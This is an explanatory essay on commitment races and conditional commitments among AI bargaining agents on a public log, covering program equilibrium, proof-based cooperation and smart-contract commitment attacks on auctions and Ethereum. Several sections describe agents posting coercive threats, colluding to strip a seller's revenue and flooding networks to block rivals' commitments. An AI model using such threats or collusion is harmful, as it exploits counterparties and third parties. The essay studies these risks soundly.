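*Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2008) reaches a starker result with commitments that cost a little to make and succeed with a fixed probability q. If q is less than one, both sides try to commit to taking everything, and they end in conflict with probability q². The 100-unit game shows why if we assume that an agent may demand any amount, that an agent whose commitment fails must accept whatever a committed opponent leaves it, and that the two split the money evenly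 if both commitments fail. If A posts a demand for all 100 and B posts nothing, B averages 50 × (1 − q), because it gets 50 when A's entry fails and 0 when it holds. If B also demands 100, it averages 50 × (1 − q²), which is more. With entries that bind nine times in ten, B expects 9.5 units if it demands 100 and 5 if it posts nothing. Both agents therefore demand 100, and they end with nothing 81% of the time.

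B's calculation leads it to post even after reading A's demand, as long as it has to decide before anyone knows whether that demand binds. A faster log would therefore neither cause nor prevent this clash. A quick way to establish whether A's demand binds would help, because B would then concede to a firm demand and ignore an empty one.

If commitments never fail, Ellingsen and Miettinen find three possible outcomes. In two, one side gets everything, and in the third, conflict is likely. An even split is not among them because committing carries a small fee. If A has committed to 50, B can take the remaining 50 without paying to commit. But if B doesn't commit, A does better by demanding 100. In the symmetric outcome, each side commits to 100 just often enough that the other is indifferent between paying the fee and not committing. With a fee of one unit, each commits 98% of the time and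 they clash 96% of the time. An earlier version, *Disagreement and Authority* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2007), concluded that the only alternative to costly conflict was a relationship in which one side has authority over the other.

These models leave a lot of room for disagreement, but Dutta finds less under different assumptions. In his main case, the cost of backing down can be anything from zero to more than the whole sum, and both sides learn the costs almost exactly before deciding whether to retreat. If they face the same cost, they never clash in equilibrium. When that cost is low enough, the side with the clearly larger demand has to back down, so each side wants to make the smaller demand, and incompatible demands don't last. Two agents whose deposits are visible on a log are closer to this case than to Crawford's, where costs are private. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing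 Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta again lets the players' own demands determine how firmly they are committed, and bargainers who know each other well agree at once.

A clash may also destroy only part of what is at stake. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models commitments that decay at random times. The two sides start with incompatible demands and agree once one commitment lapses, so the loss from a clash is delay. The faster commitments decay, the more equal the eventual terms.

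With more than two parties, the voting rule matters. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* examines players who can declare that they will reject any proposal below a threshold. If a deal needs everyone's consent, there is always an equilibrium that wastes some of the surplus. If a majority is enough, every equilibrium is efficient, presumably because the others can leave out a player who demands too much.

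### Races without clashes

The 100-unit game also has equilibria in which nobody clashes. If both agents expect A to post in the first round and B to hold back, neither has a reason to do anything else, so A gets 60 and B gets 40. They could also take turns, with A posting in odd rounds and B in even ones. Steg notes that his game has similar equilibria, and that what happens as the steps get shorter can depend strongly on who starts.

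To use such an equilibrium, the agents need a shared idea of who goes first. A convention such as "the seller posts first" could supply one, or the log could assign turns. Otherwise, an agent that mistakes its role will cause a clash. Two copies of the same AI model with nothing to tell them apart would have particular trouble agreeing on who goes first, since any reasoning that leads one to go first leads the other to do the same. Even when a convention works, it gives one side the larger share only because of its role.

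AIs could also avoid clashes by withdrawing a demand when they discover a conflict. Each AI could commit to demanding 60% unless it verifies that the other has made an incompatible commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk explains in a footnote why this may not work. If A will back down from any incompatible demand, B can safely post an unconditional demand for 60% and get it. A can foresee this, so it may prefer to keep its own demand unconditional. More careful conditions might avoid this problem.

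The agents may also be able to post demands other than 60. If any demand is possible, both can post 50, and neither gains by changing, but some risk remains. *Splitting a Pie* (2021) studies games where both players name a share at once and get nothing if the shares add up to more than 100%. In some equilibria of these games, players choose their demands at random. In the symmetric equilibrium the paper concentrates on, the two most likely outcomes are a breakdown and an even split.

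People do better than that, at least in the laboratory. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), pairs divided 12 euros. A proposer suggested a division, and a responder accepted or rejected it. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder nothing. In one version, both players could first commit, simultaneously and irrevocably, to a minimum share for themselves. By a standard argument, the proposer should not commit and the responder should claim 10 euros. Instead, both sides mostly committed to an even split, and in the late rounds they wasted almost none of the money, although every player met a new partner each time. In the same game without commitments, costly rejections continued.

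This is good evidence that the ability to make binding demands doesn't have to lead to conflict, even when the demands are simultaneous. It is weaker evidence about a fast log, because the players committed only once and could not race to commit first. They could also demand an even split, which the round-by-round model rules out. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain the pattern, and an AI agent instructed only to get the best price might have neither.

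### When it pays to think first

In the model, an agent learns nothing by waiting, so a demand posted in the first second is as good as one posted in the ninth minute. The model therefore leaves out Kokotajlo's main worry, that agents will commit too hastily.

Suppose early demands are badly chosen, so an agent that posts first at the start of the ten minutes gets only 20 units. The payoff from posting first then rises by 4 units a minute, to 60 at the deadline. The agent that gives way gets 40 whenever the first demand is posted, and if nobody posts, they still split 100 evenly at the deadline. With one-minute rounds, neither agent posts before the eighth minute. Each expects about 48 units, and they clash about 2% of the time.

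As the rounds get shorter, the agents post earlier. Nobody posts in the first five minutes, because going first is then worth less than the 40 that comes from going second. The two become equal at the five-minute mark, and on a nearly instant log one of the agents posts soon after. Both end up with about 40, so the faster log lowers their combined payoff by 20 units, as it did when thinking had no value. This time, nearly all of the loss comes from giving up the second half of their thinking time. Clashes are rare because there is hardly any gain from going first at that point, so judging the log by its number of clashes would make it seem to work well.

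DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* presents a more general model of this choice. Before bargaining starts, an agent can commit to something, gather information about the other agent's commitments, or prepare, which includes thinking and developing better ways to commit. The other agent learns of a commitment only after some time. DiGiovanni suggests that agents may want to make partial commitments early and put off full ones until they know more. In the example above, an agent might post at the start that it will never accept less than 40, and decide on its actual demand in the ninth minute. This would protect it without using up its thinking time, although the other agent would still have a reason to post a full demand first.

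DiGiovanni also does not assume that the agents will reach an equilibrium or judge each other accurately, and the percentages in the tables depend on both assumptions. In the race with a single round, each agent posts 20% of the time in equilibrium. If each believes that the other will post only 10% of the time, posting seems to be worth 54 and holding back 49, so both post and the clash is certain. If each believes that the other will post 30% of the time, holding back seems better, by 47 to 42, so they both hold back and split the money evenly. A small error about the other agent changes the outcome far more than any change in the speed of the log. Speed matters indirectly, because agents on a faster log have less time to learn about each other. Races measured on exchanges and blockchains may show how much this matters in practice.

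## How could agents tie their commitments to each other's logged terms?

The demands in the race were fixed numbers that didn't depend on what the other agent posted. A log can also hold conditional commitments, whose content depends on what others have committed to. With these, an agent can make a generous promise that lapses if the other side doesn't reciprocate.

The standard test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two agents each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses the payoffs below, with A's listed first.

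| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A earns more by defecting, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both defect and earn 1 when they could have earned 3.

Suppose A posts a binding entry: "I cooperate if and only if your entry contains exactly this text. Otherwise I defect." If B posts the same text, both cooperate and earn 3. If B posts anything else, A defects and B earns at most 1. B therefore does best to copy the text, and neither agent could then have done better with a different entry, given the other's.

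The idea comes from Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Players submit computer programs to act for them, and each program can read the other as a file. The program he proposes cooperates if the two files are identical and defects otherwise. A set of programs is a program equilibrium if no player gains by changing only their own program. Tennenholtz credits the underlying insight to John von Neumann, who pointed out that a program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

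A has no reason to hurry to post this entry. Posting it first is safe because A defects against anything except a copy, and B loses nothing by posting second.

### What conditional commitments can support

Posting first does help an agent whose terms are less friendly. Suppose A posts that it will defect 60% of the time and cooperate otherwise if B binds itself to always cooperate, and that it will always defect if B does anything else. If B accepts, A averages 4.2 and B averages 1.2. B would get at most 1 by refusing, so it accepts, and A gains from having written the terms.

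Tennenholtz proved that, in any game with a finite number of actions, programs can support every outcome the players could reach by randomizing independently, as long as each player gets at least its threat point. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can, which is 1 in the table. His program works for any number of players. It lists what each should do and how the others will punish anyone who submits a different text. All the players submit the same text, but each has its own number, so one text can give a buyer and a seller different tasks.

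Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, went further for two players, showing that a single set of conditional commitments can support every outcome above the threat points, including outcomes that require the players to randomize together. In one of their games, each player can fight or relinquish. Each gets 2 if both fight and nothing if neither does. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. When the players randomize independently, the best equal result is about 3.1 each on average. A joint lottery over which one fights gives them 5 each on average.

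To run the lottery without a referee, each player includes a random number between 0 and 1 in its commitment. The two numbers are added, and the part after the decimal point decides who fights. If either number is truly random, so is the result, so neither player can rig the lottery alone. But each number must stay hidden until both players have committed. On a log that shows entries immediately, the second agent could read the first number and choose its own to win. Kalai and colleagues suggest a way to hide the choice in a simpler version, where each player picks one of two options. The player posts a large number that is the product of either two or three primes, and nobody else can feasibly tell which until the player reveals the factors. On a log, posting a hash of the random number would also keep it hidden until the player reveals it.

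The theorem relies on the strong assumptions that the players know each other's payoffs, that each commitment can respond to exactly which commitment the other side chose, and that every pair of commitments produces a definite action. Players may also decline to commit. Kalai and colleagues studied what is mathematically possible and left open whether anyone would use such devices in practice. The theorem also doesn't predict which of the many possible outcomes will occur. Mutual defection, for example, remains an equilibrium, because an agent that expects the other to defect regardless gains nothing by posting a conditional offer.

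### Breaking the circle

If A commits to an action that depends on B's, and B commits to one that depends on A's, there may be no pair of actions that satisfies both commitments. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise an item at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. The same problem arises in the Prisoner's Dilemma if A promises to do whatever B does and B promises to do the opposite of what A does.

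Their solution is to let a commitment respond only to the text of the other commitment, not to the resulting action. If each shop promises to undercut the other's posted price by $50, and both have posted $500, both sell at $450. Log entries suit this rule because they are posted texts.

The simplest such rule is to check for an exact match, as Tennenholtz's program does, but it is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that an agent written in C++ and one written in Python would defect against each other even if they followed the same policy. Comparing hashes is just as strict, because one extra space changes the hash. A log eases the problem because the second agent can copy the first entry, but this doesn't help two agents that have already committed to different wordings.

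*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) proposes another solution, which replaces matching with proof. Each agent searches for a formal proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. This still looks circular, because each agent will cooperate only if it finds a proof that the other will.

Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves this. By this theorem, if a proof system can show that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement. Take the statement "both agents cooperate". If it had a proof, both agents would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The system can reproduce this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the statement, and both agents' searches succeed. The original agents could not run on a real computer, but the 2016 paper proved a version of the theorem for agents that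 search only proofs up to a limited length.

In this design, what an agent does when it finds no proof matters a great deal. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) studied a cautious agent, which defects unless it can prove the other will cooperate, paired with a trusting agent, which cooperates unless it can prove the other will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, and any proof about one into an equally long proof about the other. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions. The cautious agent never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects, while the trusting agent cooperates. With the payoffs above, the cautious agent earns 5 and the trusting one nothing. Duclaux and colleagues checked the result in Lean, a computer proof checker.

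It is hard to prove how another agent will act when that agent is a large neural network. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed simulation instead. His program cooperates with some small probability, and otherwise simulates how the other program would act against it and copies that action. If two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one program cooperates without simulating, and every program back up the chain then copies that cooperation. If the chance of stopping is 5%, the chain contains 20 programs on average. The agent loses a little by sometimes cooperating with a program that always defects. That program earns 1.2 on average instead of 1, still far below the 3 it could earn by cooperating.

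With three agents, each simulation has to start two more, so the number of simulations can grow without end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, so that they stop at the same depth. These programs can support any outcome in which every player gets more than its threat point. Without shared random numbers, simulation cannot support every outcome that Tennenholtz's exact matching can. A log could publish the numbers, but this would work only if the agents could not predict them when posting their programs.

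*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) finds that proof-based programs and programs with a random stop cooperate with each other, so agents that use different methods may still be able to cooperate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters of the other agent's code. This approach would suit log entries in ordinary English, but a model that misreads an entry could defect against an agent that meant to cooperate.

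### What the log adds

In Tennenholtz's model, players hand their programs to a computer that runs them together. Agents that meet on the internet have no such computer, but a log can partly replace it. Agent A's commitment can refer to agent B's log entry by its hash, so B can't later replace the text without A noticing.

A log can't show that an agent does what its entry says. Duclaux and colleagues study agents that receive only partial information about each other's programs. They show that if both agents can always switch to a program that behaves differently but looks the same to the other side, the only stable outcomes (leaving aside players that pick their programs at random) are those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means both defect. Log entries promising cooperation would therefore not sustain it if agents could secretly run other code. In their simulations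 of the Prisoner's Dilemma, more transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium. It also led to more cooperation in a model of evolution where the more successful programs spread.

Special hardware could close part of this gap. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that can prove to outsiders which code is running inside them. A log entry could include such a proof, although researchers have broken into these environments by measuring side effects such as the timing of memory access.

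A log is also useful when a deal needs several signatures. Suppose three agents want a dataset that costs 30 and is worth 15 to each of them. An agent that binds itself to pay 10 could lose the money if the others back out. The agents can avoid this with an assurance contract, in which each posts "I pay 10 once A, B and C have all posted this text". No one owes anything until the last entry arrives, so posting early is safe. If A withdraws at about the same time as C posts, the log shows which entry came first, and A is bound only if it was C's.

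Kalai and colleagues describe ordinary contracts in the same way. A property sale, for example, takes effect only if the buyer and seller sign the same document. They add that a buyer and seller are unlikely to pick the same contract without talking first, because so many contracts would leave both better off. Requiring everyone to sign also lets any one agent block the deal, so C may refuse to post until the others agree to pay 12 each and leave it with 6.

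### A refusal in the 100-unit game

In the 100-unit game, A can use a log entry to protect itself from a demand for 60. Suppose A posts, "I accept 50 and refuse anything worse." If B sees this before committing, it settles for 50, because demanding 60 would get it nothing.

| | B posts nothing | B posts 60 | B posts the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A posts nothing** | A 50, B 50 | A 40, B 60 | A 50, B 50 |
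| **A posts 60** | A 60, B 40 | A 0, B 0 | A 0, B 0 |
| **A posts the refusal** | A 50, B 50 | A 0, B 0 | A 50, B 50 |

Two refusals are compatible, so racing to post them does no harm. But the refusal doesn't stop the race by itself. On a very fast log, each agent in the earlier model has a one-in-three chance of posting a demand for 60 in any given round. An agent that posts the refusal in the first round against such an opponent gets 50 two-thirds of the time and nothing otherwise. That averages about 33, less than the 40 it would get by always giving way. The refusal makes sense only if the agent expects others to refuse as well, or at least not to demand 60. If A is certain that B won't demand 60 in this round, A does better by asking for 50 than for 60 if the chance that B is about to post a refusal is more than one in six.

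An agent could make others expect this by posting its refusal long before any negotiation, where every future partner can find it. This depends on the log being permanent, while its speed hardly matters. The drawback, as with a hasty demand for 60, is that the agent commits without knowing the deal. If B has an offer of 55 from another buyer, A's refusal drives B away, although both would have been better off with 60 for B and 40 for A.

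### Conditions on private information

A could allow for such cases by promising to accept less from an agent that proves it has a better offer. But B may not want to show its offer, because A would learn the least that B would accept. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example of this problem in which one country offers another a share of a disputed territory without knowing how strong the other's army is. The second country could prove its strength by letting inspectors in, but they would also discover its weak point, which the first country could attack. So a strong country may refuse inspection, receive too low an offer and go to war, even though both sides would prefer a settlement.

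DiGiovanni and Clifton let each player make both its actions and its disclosures conditional. The second country would admit inspectors only if the first had bound itself to a settlement and to leaving the weak point alone. They prove that such commitments can support any outcome the players could reach by pooling their information, as long as each player expects to get at least as much as the others could limit it to. That includes every outcome that wastes nothing. Some of those outcomes can't be reached without conditional disclosure.

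The proof relies on commitments that recognize each other exactly, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also build a more tolerant program based on Oesterheld's random stop. If the program discloses and cooperates unconditionally with probability ε, another player can gain at most u × (1/(1 − ε)² − 1) by departing from the equilibrium, where u is the highest payoff in the game. When ε is 1%, this limit is about 2% of u.

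Posting such a program on a public log could defeat its purpose, because readers might find the secrets in its code. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the private data separate from the code that governs strategy. Alternatively, copies of the agents could inspect each other inside a sealed system that erases itself if a copy tries to leave with information the other agent chose not to disclose. They acknowledge that today's AI systems aren't transparent enough for this. They also warn that agents from different developers might be unable to verify each other's commitments unless the developers coordinate.

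### Two ideas of a fair split

All of these methods need the agents to aim for compatible outcomes. In the 100-unit game, if any demand is possible, conditional entries can support a 90-10 split as well as an even one. Suppose A posts that it will accept nothing less than 50, and B, which found the customer and thinks it deserves a little more, posts that it will accept nothing less than 55. If neither has seen the other's entry, they lose all 100 units over a difference of 5. Both agents meant to be fair, as in the case of two AIs with different bargaining solutions in Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem*. Those AIs bind themselves many years before they meet, so a faster log wouldn't have helped unless they had read it before choosing their principles.

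An agent can reduce the losses from such disagreements by giving way some of the time. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argues that bargainers can concede just enough, unlike the drivers in Chicken, who must either stand firm or swerve completely. In the 100-unit game, A could bind itself to accept B's demand for 55 nine times in ten and to refuse it otherwise. B would then average 49.5, slightly less than it would get from an even split, so B has no reason to demand 55 unless it sincerely believes it is owed that much. If B demands it anyway, the deal fails only 10% of the time, and A averages 40.5 instead of the nothing it would get by always refusing. A larger demand would need a higher chance of refusal, which for a demand of 80 would be more than 37.5%.

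The Center on Long-Term Risk favours safe Pareto improvements, which don't require the agents to agree on what is fair. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. In one of its examples, the agents bargain as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they honour the outcome of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. In the 100-unit game, a coin toss could serve the same purpose. If A has demanded 50 and B 55, the winner of the toss gets its demand and the loser gets the rest, so all 100 units are shared out. On average, A gets 47.5 and B gets 52.5.

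B might ask for more if it knows a clash will do so little damage. If A still asks for 50 and B demands everything, the coin toss gives B an average of 75. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects agents to accept such an arrangement only if it doesn't lead the other side to raise its demands. One condition it considers is that each agent must demand exactly what it would have demanded if the other had refused to take part. B would have to check that A had met this condition, which means knowing what A would have posted if B had refused. The agents could also disagree about which improvement to adopt, and would then have to bargain over that too.

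## Can conditional entries be used as threats?

An agent can use a conditional entry to make a threat as well as to support cooperation. The closest formal model of an ordered, public and irrevocable log comes from research on smart contracts, which nobody can change once they are posted. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) studies how a game changes when its players can post such contracts before playing.

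The game can be drawn as a tree, with a fork wherever a player has to choose. Posting a contract amounts to cutting off some of one's own branches in advance, because the other players only care which moves remain possible. Choosing a contract then becomes a new move at the top of the tree, with one branch for every possible set of cuts. When several players can post contracts, the first to post can make its cuts depend on what the others post later. Rational players reason backwards from the ends of this larger tree.

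*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) defines a commitment as absolute if its owner cannot revoke it and it can depend on the content of other players' commitments. Tennenholtz's programs have both properties, but players submit them simultaneously. In Landis and Schwartzbach's model, players commit in sequence, and the order can decide who wins.

### Why it pays to post first

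Landis and Schwartzbach illustrate this with a story in their forum post *Smart Contract Commitment Attacks*. Boris wants Alice's sandwich and controls a doomsday machine. If he merely says he will blow up the world, she can ignore him, since he would rather go without the sandwich. If he has already programmed the machine to go off unless he gets it, and shows her the code, she hands it over. At breakfast the next day, Alice tells Boris that her computer will lock up her sandwich and not release it if he programs his machine to make the threat. Boris then has no reason to program it.

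In the 100-unit game, A also has to log its refusal before B logs its demand. If B has already logged a demand for 60, A gains nothing by refusing and loses the 40 it could still get.

A player with the first contract can always post one that binds it to nothing, so Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach conclude that having it is never a disadvantage. In the earlier example of two agents selling translation jobs, the agent that fixed its price first earned $18 and the other earned $25, but those prices were flat. Suppose the first agent can instead post, "I charge $5 if you bind yourself to charging $6. Otherwise I work for free." If the rival refuses, the most it can earn is $4, by charging $2 and selling two jobs. If it accepts, it earns $18, so it accepts, and the agent that posted first earns the $25. Conditional prices therefore give each agent a reason to commit first, whereas flat prices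 gave it a reason to wait.

An agent can even make its threat depend on whether the other side tries to protect itself. Landis and Schwartzbach imagine a new British prime minister writing the "letters of last resort", which tell submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike has destroyed the government. Her spies report that the enemy will know what she writes and will attack if she orders retaliation. Ordering it would provoke the attack, but forbidding it would leave the country exposed. A bully could similarly post on a log that it will never deal with anyone who has posted a refusal.

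### An auction under threat

*Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) applies the model to auctions. Suppose a seller offers two identical places to three bidders, who know each other's valuations. The low bidder values a place at 6, the middle bidder at 10 and the high bidder at 12, and each winner pays its own bid. Ordinarily the middle and high bidders both bid just over 6, because the low bidder won't bid above 6. The middle bidder gains about 4, the high bidder gains about 6, and the seller receives about 12.

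Now suppose the high bidder posts first. It binds itself to bid two cents if each of the others binds itself to bid one cent, and to bid just over 6 otherwise. If they comply, the high bidder is sure of a place and the other two draw lots for the remaining one. The middle bidder then has an even chance of a place worth 10 to it, for an average gain of 5 instead of the ordinary 4. The low bidder gains 3 on average instead of nothing, so both comply. The seller's revenue falls from 12 to three cents. The bidders' combined gain doubles from 10 to 20, even though the two places are worth a total of 2 less to the winners on average, because the low bidder may win one instead of the middle bidder.

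The threat fails if the low bidder values a place at only 3. The ordinary price is then just over 3, so the middle bidder gains 7 by refusing and only 5 by complying. In general, the middle bidder complies if the low bidder's valuation is more than half its own.

But the low bidder could also post first and make a harsher threat. It can bind itself to bid just over 10 unless the others bid one cent. If they refused, it would pay 10 for a place worth 3, which no sensible bidder would do without a binding contract. Refusing would leave the middle bidder with nothing and the high bidder with a gain of only 2, so both comply, although they do worse than in an ordinary auction.

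| Gain (rounded) | Valuations 6, 10, 12: no contracts | Valuations 6, 10, 12: high bidder posts first | Valuations 3, 10, 12: no contracts | Valuations 3, 10, 12: low bidder posts first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low bidder | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Middle bidder | 4 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| High bidder | 6 | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| Seller | 12 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The high bidder risks nothing by posting its threat, even on a slow log, because if nobody notices, it bids as usual. The low bidder gains 3 if the others see its contract in time and loses 7 if they don't, so its threat is worth making only if they see it in time more than 70% of the time. A fast, reliable log therefore makes risky threats worthwhile, as it did with the early demand for 60.

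The attack can also work in large auctions. Landis and Schwartzbach calculate that if valuations are random and evenly spread, it will almost certainly work as long as bidders outnumber places by less than 53%. The poster can win over a few bidders with unusually high valuations by promising them places. The same holds for Ethereum's fee system, in which users bid for space in the next block. Risk aversion makes the attack harder, since a cautious middle bidder may prefer a sure 4 to an even chance of 10.

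### Which games resist

Landis and Schwartzbach call a game "Stackelberg resilient" if letting players post contracts, in any order, leaves its equilibrium payoffs unchanged. A game in which everyone prefers the same outcome and already reaches it is trivially resilient.

With more than two players, deciding whether a game is resilient is NP-hard even if only one player can post, so computer scientists know of no method that is fast in every case and doubt that one exists. The general problem is PSPACE-hard, which they believe is harder still. A fast method exists for two players who can see all earlier moves. The difficulty gives little protection, because an attacker needs only one threat that works, while a market designer has to rule out all of them.

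Two escrow contracts from the literature show how a small difference in design can determine whether such a threat works. Both hold a buyer's payment until the seller delivers. In one, buyer and seller each put down a deposit, and the buyer loses its deposit if it disputes a correct delivery. Suppose the price is 100, the deposit is 20 and the buyer values the item at 130. The seller can bind itself not to deliver unless the buyer commits to a false dispute. The buyer complies because it still gains 10 (130 − 100 − 20), while refusing would gain it nothing. The seller earns the same as in an honest sale, so the attack requires a seller willing to harm the buyer for no gain. The other contract sends disputes to an outside arbiter that sometimes makes mistakes. A false dispute could cost the seller money, so the seller has no reason to provoke one, and Landis and Schwartzbach prove that this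 contract is resilient.

A third agent can sometimes defuse a threat, but only if it posts early enough. Their example can be told as a deal among three agents. A chooses to deal with either B or C, and the chosen agent then picks one of two options. The table ranks the outcomes for each agent, with 4 as the best.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A picks B, which keeps its usual terms | 3 | 4 | 4 |
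| A picks B, which makes a concession | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| A picks C, which suits itself | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| A picks C, which protects B | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Without contracts, A picks B, and B keeps its usual terms. If A can post before B, it can threaten to pick C unless B binds itself to the concession. C would then do what is best for itself, which is B's worst result, so B concedes. C loses most from the concession, and could prevent it by posting before A that it will protect B if A makes the threat. B could then safely refuse. But if C posts last, it already knows whether B has refused. If B has, C does better by acting in its own interest, so B can't rely on C's help.

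### Whoever controls the order

When agents post contracts on a blockchain, whoever assembles the next block can leave out a contract it dislikes. Landis and Schwartzbach point out in a grant proposal that this party in effect has the first contract. A log's operator would be in the same position if it could hold back entries.

Landis and Schwartzbach (2024), in *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments*, work out what a block producer could gain. They compare producers to popsicle sellers along a one-way boardwalk, where a user can buy from the first seller or walk on to a later one. Suppose the popsicle is worth 1 at the start and loses 10% of its value with each step. Without contracts, the first seller can charge at most 0.1 because the next will sell for nothing, so the user keeps 0.9.

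The seller with the first contract can commit to charge nothing if any later seller commits to a price below 1. Undercutting it would then earn nothing, so the others charge 1, and the user gives the first seller the whole value. The threat is weak because the later sellers earn nothing whether or not they comply, so they have no incentive to comply. Landis and Schwartzbach suggest that the first seller could pay them a small amount, or enter them in a draw for it.

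*Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (Sarenche, Tas and colleagues, 2024) describes a threat of this kind in Ethereum's rules. In each twelve-second slot, one participant proposes a block and a committee votes on it. Voters receive part of their reward only if the next proposer includes their votes. That proposer can announce in advance that it will include only votes that reject the new block and support the one before it. If voters comply to get their reward, the new block drops out of the chain and the next proposer collects the value it contained. The paper estimates the gain at about €170 per block, or 56% more than the usual reward. Voters could defeat the simplest version of the attack by refusing together, but an attacker that controls several proposers can make the attack succeed in every equilibrium. The paper proposes letting the next committee, instead of a single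 proposer, decide which votes arrived on time.

Programmers can already build some conditional contracts of this sort. In *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?*, Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues (2025) wrote and tested three contracts that bribe Ethereum's participants, for example to vote for the briber's blocks or to leave the network. These contracts reward compliance instead of punishing refusal, but the briber and the recipient don't need to trust each other.

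### What stands in the way

Landis and Schwartzbach doubt that the attacks they describe can be carried out today. They argue that the attacks would be so lucrative that someone would already have used them. Ethereum doesn't let a user make a fee depend on the state of a contract, and one contract can hardly inspect another. Rice's theorem also implies that no program can work out in general how any other program will behave. They add that a contract could avoid having to predict the other program's behavior by checking only whether the other player has posted a program with a particular hash. A threat also has no effect on players who haven't heard of it.

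Most of these obstacles look weaker for AI agents that read and write ordinary language. Such an agent can make its bid depend on anything it can read, and anyone who checks the log will see every threat. The agent could also skip the hash check, but if it misread an entry, it might carry out its threat against bidders that had complied. That mistake would leave the high bidder with an ordinary auction but cost the low bidder 7. The argument that someone would already have done it is weak for agents that have only recently begun to trade.

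The harder requirement is that the threat be irrevocable. A smart contract must carry out even a ruinous threat, but a language model can reconsider, and its owner can switch it off. Others therefore have no reason to believe it would pay 10 for a place worth 3. To make the threat credible, it would need a deposit larger than the loss of 7, forfeited if it backed down, and someone to judge whether it had. Threats that cost nothing to carry out, like the high bidder's, don't need this backing, so they would probably appear first.

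### The same devices used for cooperation

Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2025), in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, study contracts that respond to what others do rather than to the text of their contracts. Suppose three agents can each put up to 10 units into a shared dataset, and each binds itself to match the average of the other two, rounded down. All three giving 10 is consistent with these contracts. If one instead binds itself to give nothing, each of the other two must give half of what the other gives, rounded down, so both give nothing and the free-rider loses the benefit of their contributions. All three giving nothing is also consistent with the original contracts, but Gudmundsson and Hougaard assume that players judge the arrangement by its best consistent outcome.

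They also single out "safe" contracts, which guarantee their owner at least as much as it could have secured alone, whatever the others do. Safe contracts can sustain cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The low bidder's threat is not safe, because that bidder could end up losing 7. The high bidder's threat is safe, but it still takes away nearly all of the seller's revenue. Requiring safety therefore rules out threats that would hurt whoever makes them, but not collusion against a third party, which the bidders could fairly describe as cooperation.

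Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, argue that blockchains already support both cooperation and exploitation. Software agents use them to coordinate with strangers who have strong reasons to cheat, with millions to billions of dollars at stake. Block producers see users' orders early and profit by inserting their own before or after them. Sun and colleagues also cite research in which an AI agent learned to propose contracts that kept nearly all the gains from cooperation for itself. Their paper relies on such examples and reports no new experiments, and most of its authors work for blockchain organizations.

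If developers deploy such systems, Sun and colleagues expect agents to compete to be the "Stackelberg player", the one whose commitment the others must adapt to. One method they mention is flooding the network so that rivals' commitments never reach the party coordinating the deal. On a bargaining log, delaying a rival's entry by one round would help an agent as much as posting one round earlier.

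## Why might an agent refuse to read the log before committing?

A threat posted on a log can't sway an agent that hasn't read it. An agent might therefore commit before reading the log, even though the log would show it how to avoid a clash. In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni works through the reasons for doing so and asks why two advanced AIs would end up with incompatible demands if they can make fully credible conditional commitments and face no problems from private information.

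### Three ways to avoid a clash

In his example, one agent has registered its program on a server both sides trust, and the other can look it up before choosing its own. Suppose A registers a program for the 100-unit game. If B looks, it can choose a demand that fits A's. But A can add a clause: "If B read this before committing, I demand 60. Otherwise I demand 50." A reasons that if B looks, it probably wants to fit its demand to what it finds, so it will probably give way.

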